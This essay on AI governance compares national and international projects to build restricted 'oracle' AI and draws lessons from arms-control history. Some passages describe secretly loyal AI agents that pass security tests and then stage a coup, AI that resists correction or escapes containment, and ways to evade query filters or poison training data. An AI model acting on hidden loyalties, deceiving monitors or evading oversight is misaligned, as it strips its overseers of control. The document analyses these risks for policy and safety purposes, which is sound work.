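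If an international project waits until restricted AI is ready, the leading country may no longer want to join. A state that doesn't know whether it will win a race has reason to accept rules that protect the loser, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to become less willing to accept them as it grows more confident of winning.

### National designs

A national project doesn't need other governments' consent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies to take part, perhaps through a joint venture, and their core researchers to move to a secure site. He compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons and wrote that its holders would dominate everyone else.

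In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. A project with this goal would have little reason to begin with a slower, restricted system.

Katzke and Futerman observed a month later that such ideas were gaining influence in American politics but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. President Trump's November 2025 executive order on the Genesis Mission invoked the Manhattan Project, but the mission applies AI to scientific research and leaves AI companies privately owned.

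Supporters of a national project often argue that moving fast would give it a lead that it could later use for safety work. This works only if the project keeps its lead while it slows down, which depends partly on secrecy. In Gan's model, even halving the rate of copying gained the leader only about three months.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that any project could keep its secrets from a rival superpower. They argue that closing every route for spies could take years. At most American AI companies, they write, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding these people would send talent abroad, and moving the rest to an isolated site would disrupt their work. A project that took these measures could lose much of the lead it was trying to protect.

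A single project with a lead over its rivals might not use the extra time for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who believed they were in a race could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was defeat. A restricted-first project would need leaders willing to move slowly even when intelligence reports suggested that a rival was catching up.

### The Manhattan Trap

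Katzke and Futerman argue that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant its supporters' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act above all to survive. They reason that such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because other states could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. The new system would also have to overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

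On these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished, believing it could keep the conflict limited. It might also steal the research, which would end the project's lead. If its spies failed, the rival would have a stronger reason to use force.

A project could avoid this danger if its rival didn't understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the two wouldn't be racing. The project could try to hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because a rival can watch construction, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. The rival might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race itself, but the race would have to be very close, which would leave almost no time for safety.

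A restricted-first plan inside a national project has a serious problem because it works only with a long lead, and that lead would give a rival a reason to attack.

A project that escaped attack could still lose control of its own system. A machine able to overpower any army would be extremely dangerous if it acted against its makers' wishes, and a sudden leap in capability would leave them little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman warn that even if the project kept control, the few people in charge could gain enough power to threaten democracy at home.

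They represent the choice with a set of illustrative payoffs. The table gives the payoff to one of two identical states.

| What the state does | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is holding back. A state that also holds back can expect 10p, while one that races can expect 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, fairly weak inspection would prevent a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would have to be at least 50% sure that the other was holding back.

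A cautious government might still race if it expected its rival to. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials put the chance of losing control of their own superintelligence at 10%. They believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control, so they build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse their decision.

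The argument applies only to governments that accept both assumptions. A government that expects large but gradual gains from AI has less reason to fear that a rival will attack its project. It also has less reason to start a crash programme, since ordinary investment could keep it competitive. There may still be danger if a government thinks the advantage is large enough to pursue but underestimates how threatening its project looks to other countries.

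### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would disable any project that seemed likely to give a rival control over them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. A rival would fear an American project whether or not the United States could control the superintelligence it built, since either outcome would threaten the rival's survival.

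The rival could begin by spying on the project. It could then bribe or blackmail an employee to tamper with training data, or have hackers degrade a training run so that the model performed poorly. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. If covert methods failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten other targets.

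Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building the project's data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

If this is right, a national project that openly seeks dominance may gain no time at all. But mutual threats of sabotage could give restricted AI some of the protection of a pause, without a treaty. Each government would avoid the most threatening projects because it expected rivals to sabotage them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence, although they don't want it to last for decades. Alder could use the delay if rival governments didn't sabotage its own large training run.

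*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that states may end up in such a standoff by default. It cites the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents, but none of these states was a superpower that could retaliate on the same scale. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the threat of sabotage can keep both sides in check only if each can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. A government that hides its project well, or wrongly believes it has, might go ahead with it.

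Better security could also make the standoff more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government would then have to choose between letting a rival finish its project and risking a war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this by improving cyberattack capabilities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance and placing data centres far from cities. They also propose that governments promise not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences.

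Both sides also need to know which projects will provoke an attack. The AI researchers interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated AI research would work. One argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it corresponds to the danger people worry about. Self-improvement is especially hard to define, because routine software that makes code more efficient might count. Another worried that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work. A restricted system that proposed better training methods as part of alignment research could easily cross such a line.

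### Whether an oracle project would reassure rivals

A project that promised to build only a question-answering system would remove part of the threat to rivals. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence with a decisive military advantage to probably be an agent, able to act without people. If a question-answering system without goals is less likely to escape control, rivals also have less reason to fear an accident.

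Even if a project built only an oracle and promised not to build an agent, rival countries would have reason to fear how its owner used the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and an oracle could do much of this by answering questions about weapons. To reassure them, the owner would also have to give up military uses of the system or share its answers with the countries that might otherwise attack the project.

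Rivals would find the promise hard to check from outside. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence because such a project, unlike most civilian AI, would need the very largest data centres. A full-scale Scientist AI might need data centres just as large. Satellites could show the buildings and the electricity use, but not whether the developers were training an oracle or an agent. An inspector would have to see the training code and check how people used the finished system.

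A state may refuse inspections that reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes a country's military secrets. An inspector who learned how the oracle worked could help their own government build an agent from the same design. This risk matters less to a developer like Alder, which plans to give away its alignment methods. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative.

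Even a truthful report could soon be out of date, because the owner could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps without another large training run. A digital key that controlled only training would not prevent this. Rivals would need to monitor the system's use continuously and have some way to shut it down, such as the joint off-switches Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Rivals could most easily believe a promise to build only restricted AI if it came from an international project where their own engineers worked on site and their governments helped control the computers. MacAskill's design would reassure the member states, but China, as a non-member, would have to rely on what they told it. A secret national project would be the least convincing, because the measures that kept out spies would also keep out anyone who could confirm that it was building an oracle. To reassure its rivals,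 a government would have to give up some secrecy, which might reduce the lead that gave its researchers time to work on restricted AI.

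## The dangers of concentrating development

The secrecy that protects a single project from foreign spies also hides it from people at home who might need to stop it. If the project has a monopoly, those people will have no comparable AI to use against it. Disaster still isn't certain, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who expects concentrated power to end in catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody manages to correct it. Spreading powerful AI widely isn't necessarily safe either, because governments may be unable to monitor it.

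A monopoly's power could grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead can become a large one even if both sides follow the same path of growth. A country six months ahead of its rival keeps the same proportional lead if their economies double at regular intervals, but that lead grows if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose each country's output is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches some limit. With a six-month lead, the leader's output is 10% larger than its rival's when the leader is five years from the limit, twice as large when it is six months away, and seven times as large when it is one month away.

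Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The note, a work in progress, also says that bottlenecks might slow the leader and let competitors catch up. A project that used restricted AI only for alignment research would probably gain power more slowly, but its leaders could change their minds about how to use the AI.

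### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. The paper describes several ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

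The leaders of a government or an army could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. They would need agents for this, because an oracle can't guard a building or run a ministry. An oracle could replace some of the analysts, lawyers and planners who would otherwise learn of a plot to seize power, but people would still have to act on its advice.

Leaders of an AI project could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass security tests and then carry out a coup after the army deploys them. These robots are agents too, whereas a secretly loyal oracle could only slant its answers, which is a slower and less certain way to take power. But Bengio's argument that Scientist AI would have no hidden goals gives little reassurance here, because it concerns goals that might arise by accident in training, and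 these developers would add the loyalty on purpose. They could also ask an honest oracle how to hide such a loyalty in someone else's agents.

Expert answers alone are more useful to senior officials who keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues warn that such people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in four areas and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. The table shows what an oracle could provide in each area and what would still need an agent or human helpers.

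| Ability | What an oracle could provide | What would still need an agent or people |
|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons | Designs and predictions of how well they would work | Testing and manufacture |
| Planning strategy | A plan, with forecasts of how opponents would respond | Carrying it out and reporting back |
| Persuasion | Arguments likely to work on a particular audience | Delivering them, especially in millions of separate conversations |
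| Cyber offence | Weaknesses in a target's software and ways to exploit them | Running the attack and adapting to the defenders |

Restriction therefore protects well against an army of loyal machines, but much less against a well-advised group of people. Such a group still needs accomplices, any of whom might expose it. Restriction may also make a coup less likely to end in an AI takeover. Plotters who relied on agents would have to give them a lot of power when few people were free to watch them, and misaligned agents could use that power for themselves.

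This protection lasts only as long as the system stays restricted. If the owner turned it into an agent, a rival or customer in a competitive industry might notice, but in a secret monopoly the only people who knew might be those who work for the owner.

### Who can refuse the owner

Bostrom found oracles attractive because people can confine them, but he did not conclude that they were the safest design overall because they could be misused. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also acknowledges that an oracle's owners could use it selfishly or destructively.

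Bostrom compared the oracle with the sovereign, an AI that acts on its own. Designers could build a sovereign to give no person or group special influence and to resist later attempts to change its purpose. *From Superintelligence* therefore lists a sovereign as safe from hijacking by its operator once it is running, while an oracle offers only limited protection against foolish use. But a sovereign with the wrong purpose would resist correction just as firmly, so the restricted-first plan avoids building one early.

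A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* worried about what an aggressive leader would do with an obedient superintelligence. Institutions restrain such people today, and he thought an AI might need enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command. Scientist AI has no preferences of its own that would make it refuse. Developers can add a filter that blocks answers likely to cause great harm, as in an oracle Bostrom considered, but the owner could remove the filter or decide that it doesn't apply in an emergency.

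A monopoly makes this weakness more serious. If several companies have similar systems and one abuses its oracle, the others have the means to expose or resist it. A single project with a restricted AI has no rivals and no AI that might refuse an order, so almost all the restraint has to come from its staff and the institutions around it.

### One project, one set of mistakes

A well-meaning project could still be wrong about alignment. It might adopt one theory of what makes a system safe, train its oracle according to that theory, and use the oracle to check the design of the oracle's successor. If the theory is wrong, the same error may lead both the oracle and its makers to approve an unsafe successor.

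Comparing the answers of several oracles, as Bostrom suggested, works best if their errors are unrelated. Suppose an oracle approves an unsafe design one time in ten. Two oracles with unrelated errors would both approve it one time in a hundred. If half of each oracle's errors came from an assumption their makers shared, both would approve it slightly more than one time in twenty, and adding more oracles of the same kind could not bring the rate below one in twenty. A single project, which can easily copy an oracle, has to make a deliberate effort to build ones that really differ.

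Competing companies have a stronger motive to look for one another's mistakes than teams within a single project do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that they may examine rival systems, or publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. Merging them would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. But companies that use the same training methods can make the same mistakes, and a competitor's warning doesn't help if the others ignore it.

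A single project would also face pressure to declare success. A government that had closed or merged its AI companies would want to show that this had been worthwhile, and researchers who still had doubts would be delaying the whole country's progress. Forethought expects that slowing down at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a longer lead, if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China. Competing companies face commercial pressure to declare a product safe, but one company's announcement doesn't bind its rivals.

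Restriction reduces the danger of concentrating development while the project uses only an oracle. The oracle can state its uncertainty, and people can examine an answer before acting on it. Bostrom proposed asking an oracle whether it could find a significant flaw in a supposedly safe design and explain the flaw in twenty words or less. An honest oracle might answer that the project's evidence was weak, but the project's leaders would decide whether anyone else saw the answer. The greatest risk comes when the project builds the freer successor, because a mistake then could be irreversible.

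### The case for and against one Western project

Forethought's rough research note compares a single Western AGI project with several. It was written for feedback and covers racing, concentrated power and security.

Merging the companies would end most of the domestic race, which is what Alder needs if Birch is in the same country. Forethought thinks the gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might have slowed the separate companies anyway. Some competition also improves safety, if customers want safer systems and can recognise them.

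The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. By pooling its chips, the United States might extend its lead and later use the extra months for safety work. But a merged project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by speeding up or by trying to slow the Americans down.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one company has now. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less capable AI to improve their lives or defend their interests. It would also probably work more closely with the government, since a president can pay closer attention to one project than to several.

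The security argument for merging the companies is that thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the project could spend more on defending them. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies did. The government could also secure the companies without a merger, or require them to secure themselves. Forethought expects a merger to protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal.

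Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging projects is very unclear. Its best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It thinks the number of projects matters less than whether the arrangement, a single project or several, is a good or bad version of its kind.

Forethought disputes the claim that there is no real choice because AI development will end up in one project anyway. Training costs may reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI, two can share the market and both make a profit. Governments can also direct companies through contracts without merging them. If one company threatened to pull far ahead, the government could make it sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. This remedy would be dangerous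 with restricted AI, because the buyers could use the parameters to build agents.

The best reply to Forethought is that each project adds its own risk of catastrophe. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single equally careful project. The difference would be smaller if the projects used similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. Having several projects also creates more chances to find a good alignment method, which a responsible company could share with the rest. That would help only if the company found the method before a careless one released a dangerous system.

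The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's note puts the chance below 10% and says that a higher figure could change its conclusion. Suppose merging the companies cut this risk by a quarter but added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. Merging would be a mistake if the risk of catastrophe started at 8%, because it would remove only two points, but worthwhile if the risk started at 40%, because it would remove ten. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger could accept everything Forethought says about power and still want one project.

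Forethought also mentions a compromise in which several projects continue, but each needs permission from a central body before training a significantly more capable AI. The central body could then hold Birch back while Alder finished its restricted AI, and no one would acquire a monopoly. This would weaken the claim that a restricted-first plan needs a single project, at least when the competitors are domestic, though Forethought concedes that good regulation in such a new field is hard.

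### Safeguards and what they would cost

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure project could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement. It recommends that the project's board approve limits on the authority of AI systems used in research, and that human oversight increase as those systems speed up the research. An oracle has almost no authority, so these limits would hardly slow a restricted-first project until researchers wanted the system to run experiments as well as suggest them.

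Several member laboratories would do the most to prevent shared error, but they could also be the most expensive safeguard. Two laboratories that each trained a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would need twice as many chips as one, or more time with the same number. The project could save money by training one large oracle and paying other laboratories to test it and to try different methods on small models. Those laboratories would need the right to publish their disagreements. Plan A would preserve more variety because its companies remain separate.

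Requiring several officials or governments to all use their digital keys makes a seizure of power harder. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant compared this arrangement with launching nuclear weapons and asked how anyone could know that all the key-holders were honest. Governments with conflicting interests would be unlikely to conspire, but they would also disagree more often.

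How much the keys slow research depends on what they control. Requiring them for every question would make the oracle almost useless, while requiring them only for large training runs would cause a delay just a few times a year but leave the finished oracle open to misuse. The project could also require them for copying the parameters, removing a filter or connecting the system to tools that let it act. This would barely slow researchers asking ordinary questions, but someone plotting misuse could still ask the oracle for advice.

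Outside auditors could look for that kind of misuse by reading a log of questions and answers. If they read a random 5% of the log and an official had asked 50 forbidden questions, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If the official needed only one answer, such as the design of a weapon, their chance of finding the question would be 5%. Random checks therefore need to be combined with an automatic filter that examines every question before the oracle answers it. Both checks add little delay, but they work only if nobody can use a copy of the oracle without being logged. Auditors would also need access to the training code to look for secret loyalties, which Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to check for.

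Published rules on what people may ask would help auditors know what to look for. Bostrom thought it could matter a great deal which questions an operator asks, in what order, and who receives the answers. A plotter could divide a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Because Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries, the filter would have to compare each question with earlier ones in the log. Strict rules could also obstruct alignment research, because someone designing a safe successor needs to ask some of the same questions as a saboteur, such as how an agent might escape containment or deceive its monitors. The project could allow these questions in a closed research group with stricter auditing, though researchers would wait longer for permission to join than for any single answer.

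Protecting whistleblowers would hardly slow research, but a monopoly makes it difficult. An engineer who exposes wrongdoing at one of several companies can look for work at another, but under a monopoly there may be no other employer. The consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would also forbid its scientists from doing similar work after they leave. To protect whistleblowers, such a project would have to offer years of guaranteed pay and a legal way to take secret evidence to an outside body with the power to act on it.

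As another safeguard, Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, which would spread the benefits and make the public less dependent on the project. This would work poorly for restricted AI, because a company that can retrain an oracle can also turn it into an agent. The project could instead sell the oracle's answers to everyone under the same rules, but it could later withdraw access from its critics.

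The hardest question Forethought raises about all such arrangements is what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. A written rule might not be enough, but members could make defiance harder by placing the necessary chips in several countries and giving each country the means to switch off its share. They would have to do this before the oracle became so valuable that its owner would refuse.

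## Historical cases of arms control and shared technology projects

### Safe and dangerous atomic work

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, how the world could use atomic energy without an arms race. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, is the closest precedent for separating restricted AI from unrestricted AI.

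*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called work dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. These problems were obtaining uranium or thorium, turning it into bomb material, and building the weapon. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority do all the dangerous work. Governments and companies could do everything else under licence, including medical research with radioactive tracers and running small research reactors. With a little more supervision, they could also run some power reactors.

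The consultants wanted a monopoly because they thought inspection alone would fail. Guarding one nationally run uranium enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. Able scientists wouldn't want the job, and inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. But if only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

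The plan also left other countries time to respond to a seizure. A country that seized the fuel from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs.

By the consultants' test, a full-scale Scientist AI would be dangerous because its owner could turn it into an agent, so only the authority could train it. Alder could send it questions, much as a power company could lease the authority's fuel. Alder could also still build a narrow oracle, such as a theorem checker. It would have less freedom than under an exemption from MIRI's draft treaty, but inspection would be simpler.

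The consultants' division between safe and dangerous work was weaker than it looked. It relied partly on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs but still good for power. The consultants knew that a country could reverse the denaturing with a large effort. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) say in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that such fuel was never technically possible, although people at the time believed it was. The consultants warned that the dividing line would move as knowledge grew, and they wanted the authority to keep redrawing it. A regulator that licensed oracles would also have to keep redrawing its line, because an oracle that was hard to turn into an agent when the regulator approved it might be easy to convert a year later.

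### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch changed it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. His version also returned much of the mining and refining to private industry.

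Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its uranium, while the United States gave up little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its scientific progress and about its uranium. The United States, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

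Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Neither side changed its position in the following six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that even the friendly governments of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

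More flexible diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were also half-hearted about the plan. They wanted the bomb to help defend Europe with a smaller army, and they expected to win any arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

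One of those causes was an overestimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up. In September 1944 two senior government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to do it so quickly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. A front-runner that overestimates its lead has less reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer.

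Negotiation itself could shorten the lead. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The US government had already published an official account of how it built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Alder's government would face the same problem if it had to explain its restricted AI to China before China had agreed to anything.

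*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another lesson, from the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. This is a problem for any offer in which China opens its laboratories first and the United States decides later whether to share its models. A better offer would have both countries give up something at each stage, so that neither would be much worse off if the talks collapsed halfway. They would still have to agree on what each concession was worth.

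### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save them both money, because inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could let in enough inspectors to prove that it wasn't cheating.

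In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another watches it. Inspection must give some minimum chance of detecting a violation, τ₁, or the first state will cheat. But the more the inspectors see, the more the second state could gain by attacking or by building weapons designed to exploit what it has learned. Above some level of openness, τ₂, it would rather do one of these than keep the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if τ₁ is no higher than τ₂. If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

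States can limit weapons without inspections when they can monitor each other well enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships this way. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

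Iraq shows how a state can appear to be hiding weapons programmes that it no longer runs. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding those programmes also protected Saddam, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

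During the Cold War, talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites became good enough to count missile silos. The missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were harder to see because launchers could move them at night. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At a missile plant, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

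Outsiders can watch a large data centre being built, as they could a battleship, but the training inside is harder to observe, like the work of an aircraft factory. Governments could therefore check a limit on the size or number of data centres with less intrusive inspections than they would need for a rule that allowed only oracles. A restricted-first plan needs the second kind of rule unless one joint project does all the large-scale training, or the restricted system is small enough to fit under a general limit.

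### Agreements with and without time to respond

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. It bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but lets them work with the same germs for peaceful or protective purposes. Whether a laboratory's work is legal can therefore depend on its purpose, a situation the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had tried to avoid.

The United States had abandoned its biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, and could rely on its nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments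 learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

An agreement to build only oracles, with no inspections, would closely resemble the Biological Weapons Convention. Building oracles and building agents would need much the same staff and equipment, and a government could describe either as research. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for well over a decade. A country that hid an agent for even one year might by then be too powerful for others to stop.

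Inspectors or satellites monitored compliance with the treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, and the parties also had time to detect violations. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs make less difference. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Fifty secret warheads would have added about 3% to one side's total, and the other side could still have retaliated even if it had discovered them late.

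In practice, governments have taken a long time to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not withdraw until 2019. In Gan's model of a pause on AI, even a two-month delay in responding to a breakout makes cooperation end much sooner. The five-year delay over the INF Treaty had many political causes, and a government that feared superintelligence might act faster. Still, the parties to an AI agreement would need to settle in advance how they would respond to a violation.

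How long such treaties last is less of a worry. The INF Treaty was 27 years old when the United States made its accusation. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the United States and Russia extended New START in 2021 for five years, twice as long as the 30 months of restricted-AI work considered earlier. The treaties' duration doesn't show that they made the world much safer. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, thinks they arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, but he also credits luck.

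States may also sign for reasons that have little to do with safety. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from other challengers. The United States and China might find an AI agreement attractive for the same reason. That would make the agreement easier for them to sign, but give other countries less reason to join.

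### When joining pays

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members report their production and trade, and scientists measure CFCs in the atmosphere. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and CFC production has almost ended.

The Montreal Protocol gave countries economic reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and richer members paid into a fund to cover their additional costs. The chemical companies that made CFCs were developing substitutes and expected to sell them.

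If Bengio's design is as cheap and capable as he hopes, restricted AI could spread as CFC substitutes did. Refrigerator makers changed their coolant because a good alternative existed and the old product was losing its market, and Birch would change its training method for the same reasons. The Montreal Protocol also offers a precedent for exempting restricted AI from a wider ban. For years its members approved the use of CFCs in asthma inhalers because patients had no adequate substitute.

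The protocol could also tolerate some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted, emissions fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover. A few years of illegal CFC emissions do limited damage because the harm builds up slowly, whereas a single illegal AI agent might do all of its harm at once. An AI agreement modelled on the protocol would therefore need much better compliance from the start.

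### A pause among researchers

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that somebody might accidentally create a dangerous new microbe, and they wanted the pause to last until scientists had assessed the hazards. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the experiments could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

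Researchers seem to have kept to the pause even though nobody inspected their laboratories. Few groups could do the experiments, they knew one another, and most depended on public money that a funding agency could withdraw. The technique had no products yet, so researchers gave up little by waiting seven months except the chance to publish first.

The scientists at Asilomar also proposed an equivalent of restricted AI, which was to do the riskier experiments in weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. A suitable strain took longer to produce than expected, and it grew so poorly that it was hard to work with. Researchers accepted this safety tax because the rules in the United States applied to everyone with federal funding.

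AI developers could begin a pause the same way, with a public promise by leading researchers and a date for reviewing it. But Alder and Birch have investors and customers, and a seven-month wait could use up most of Alder's lead. The pause also had no effect on a government that meant to cheat. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme.

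### National and shared projects

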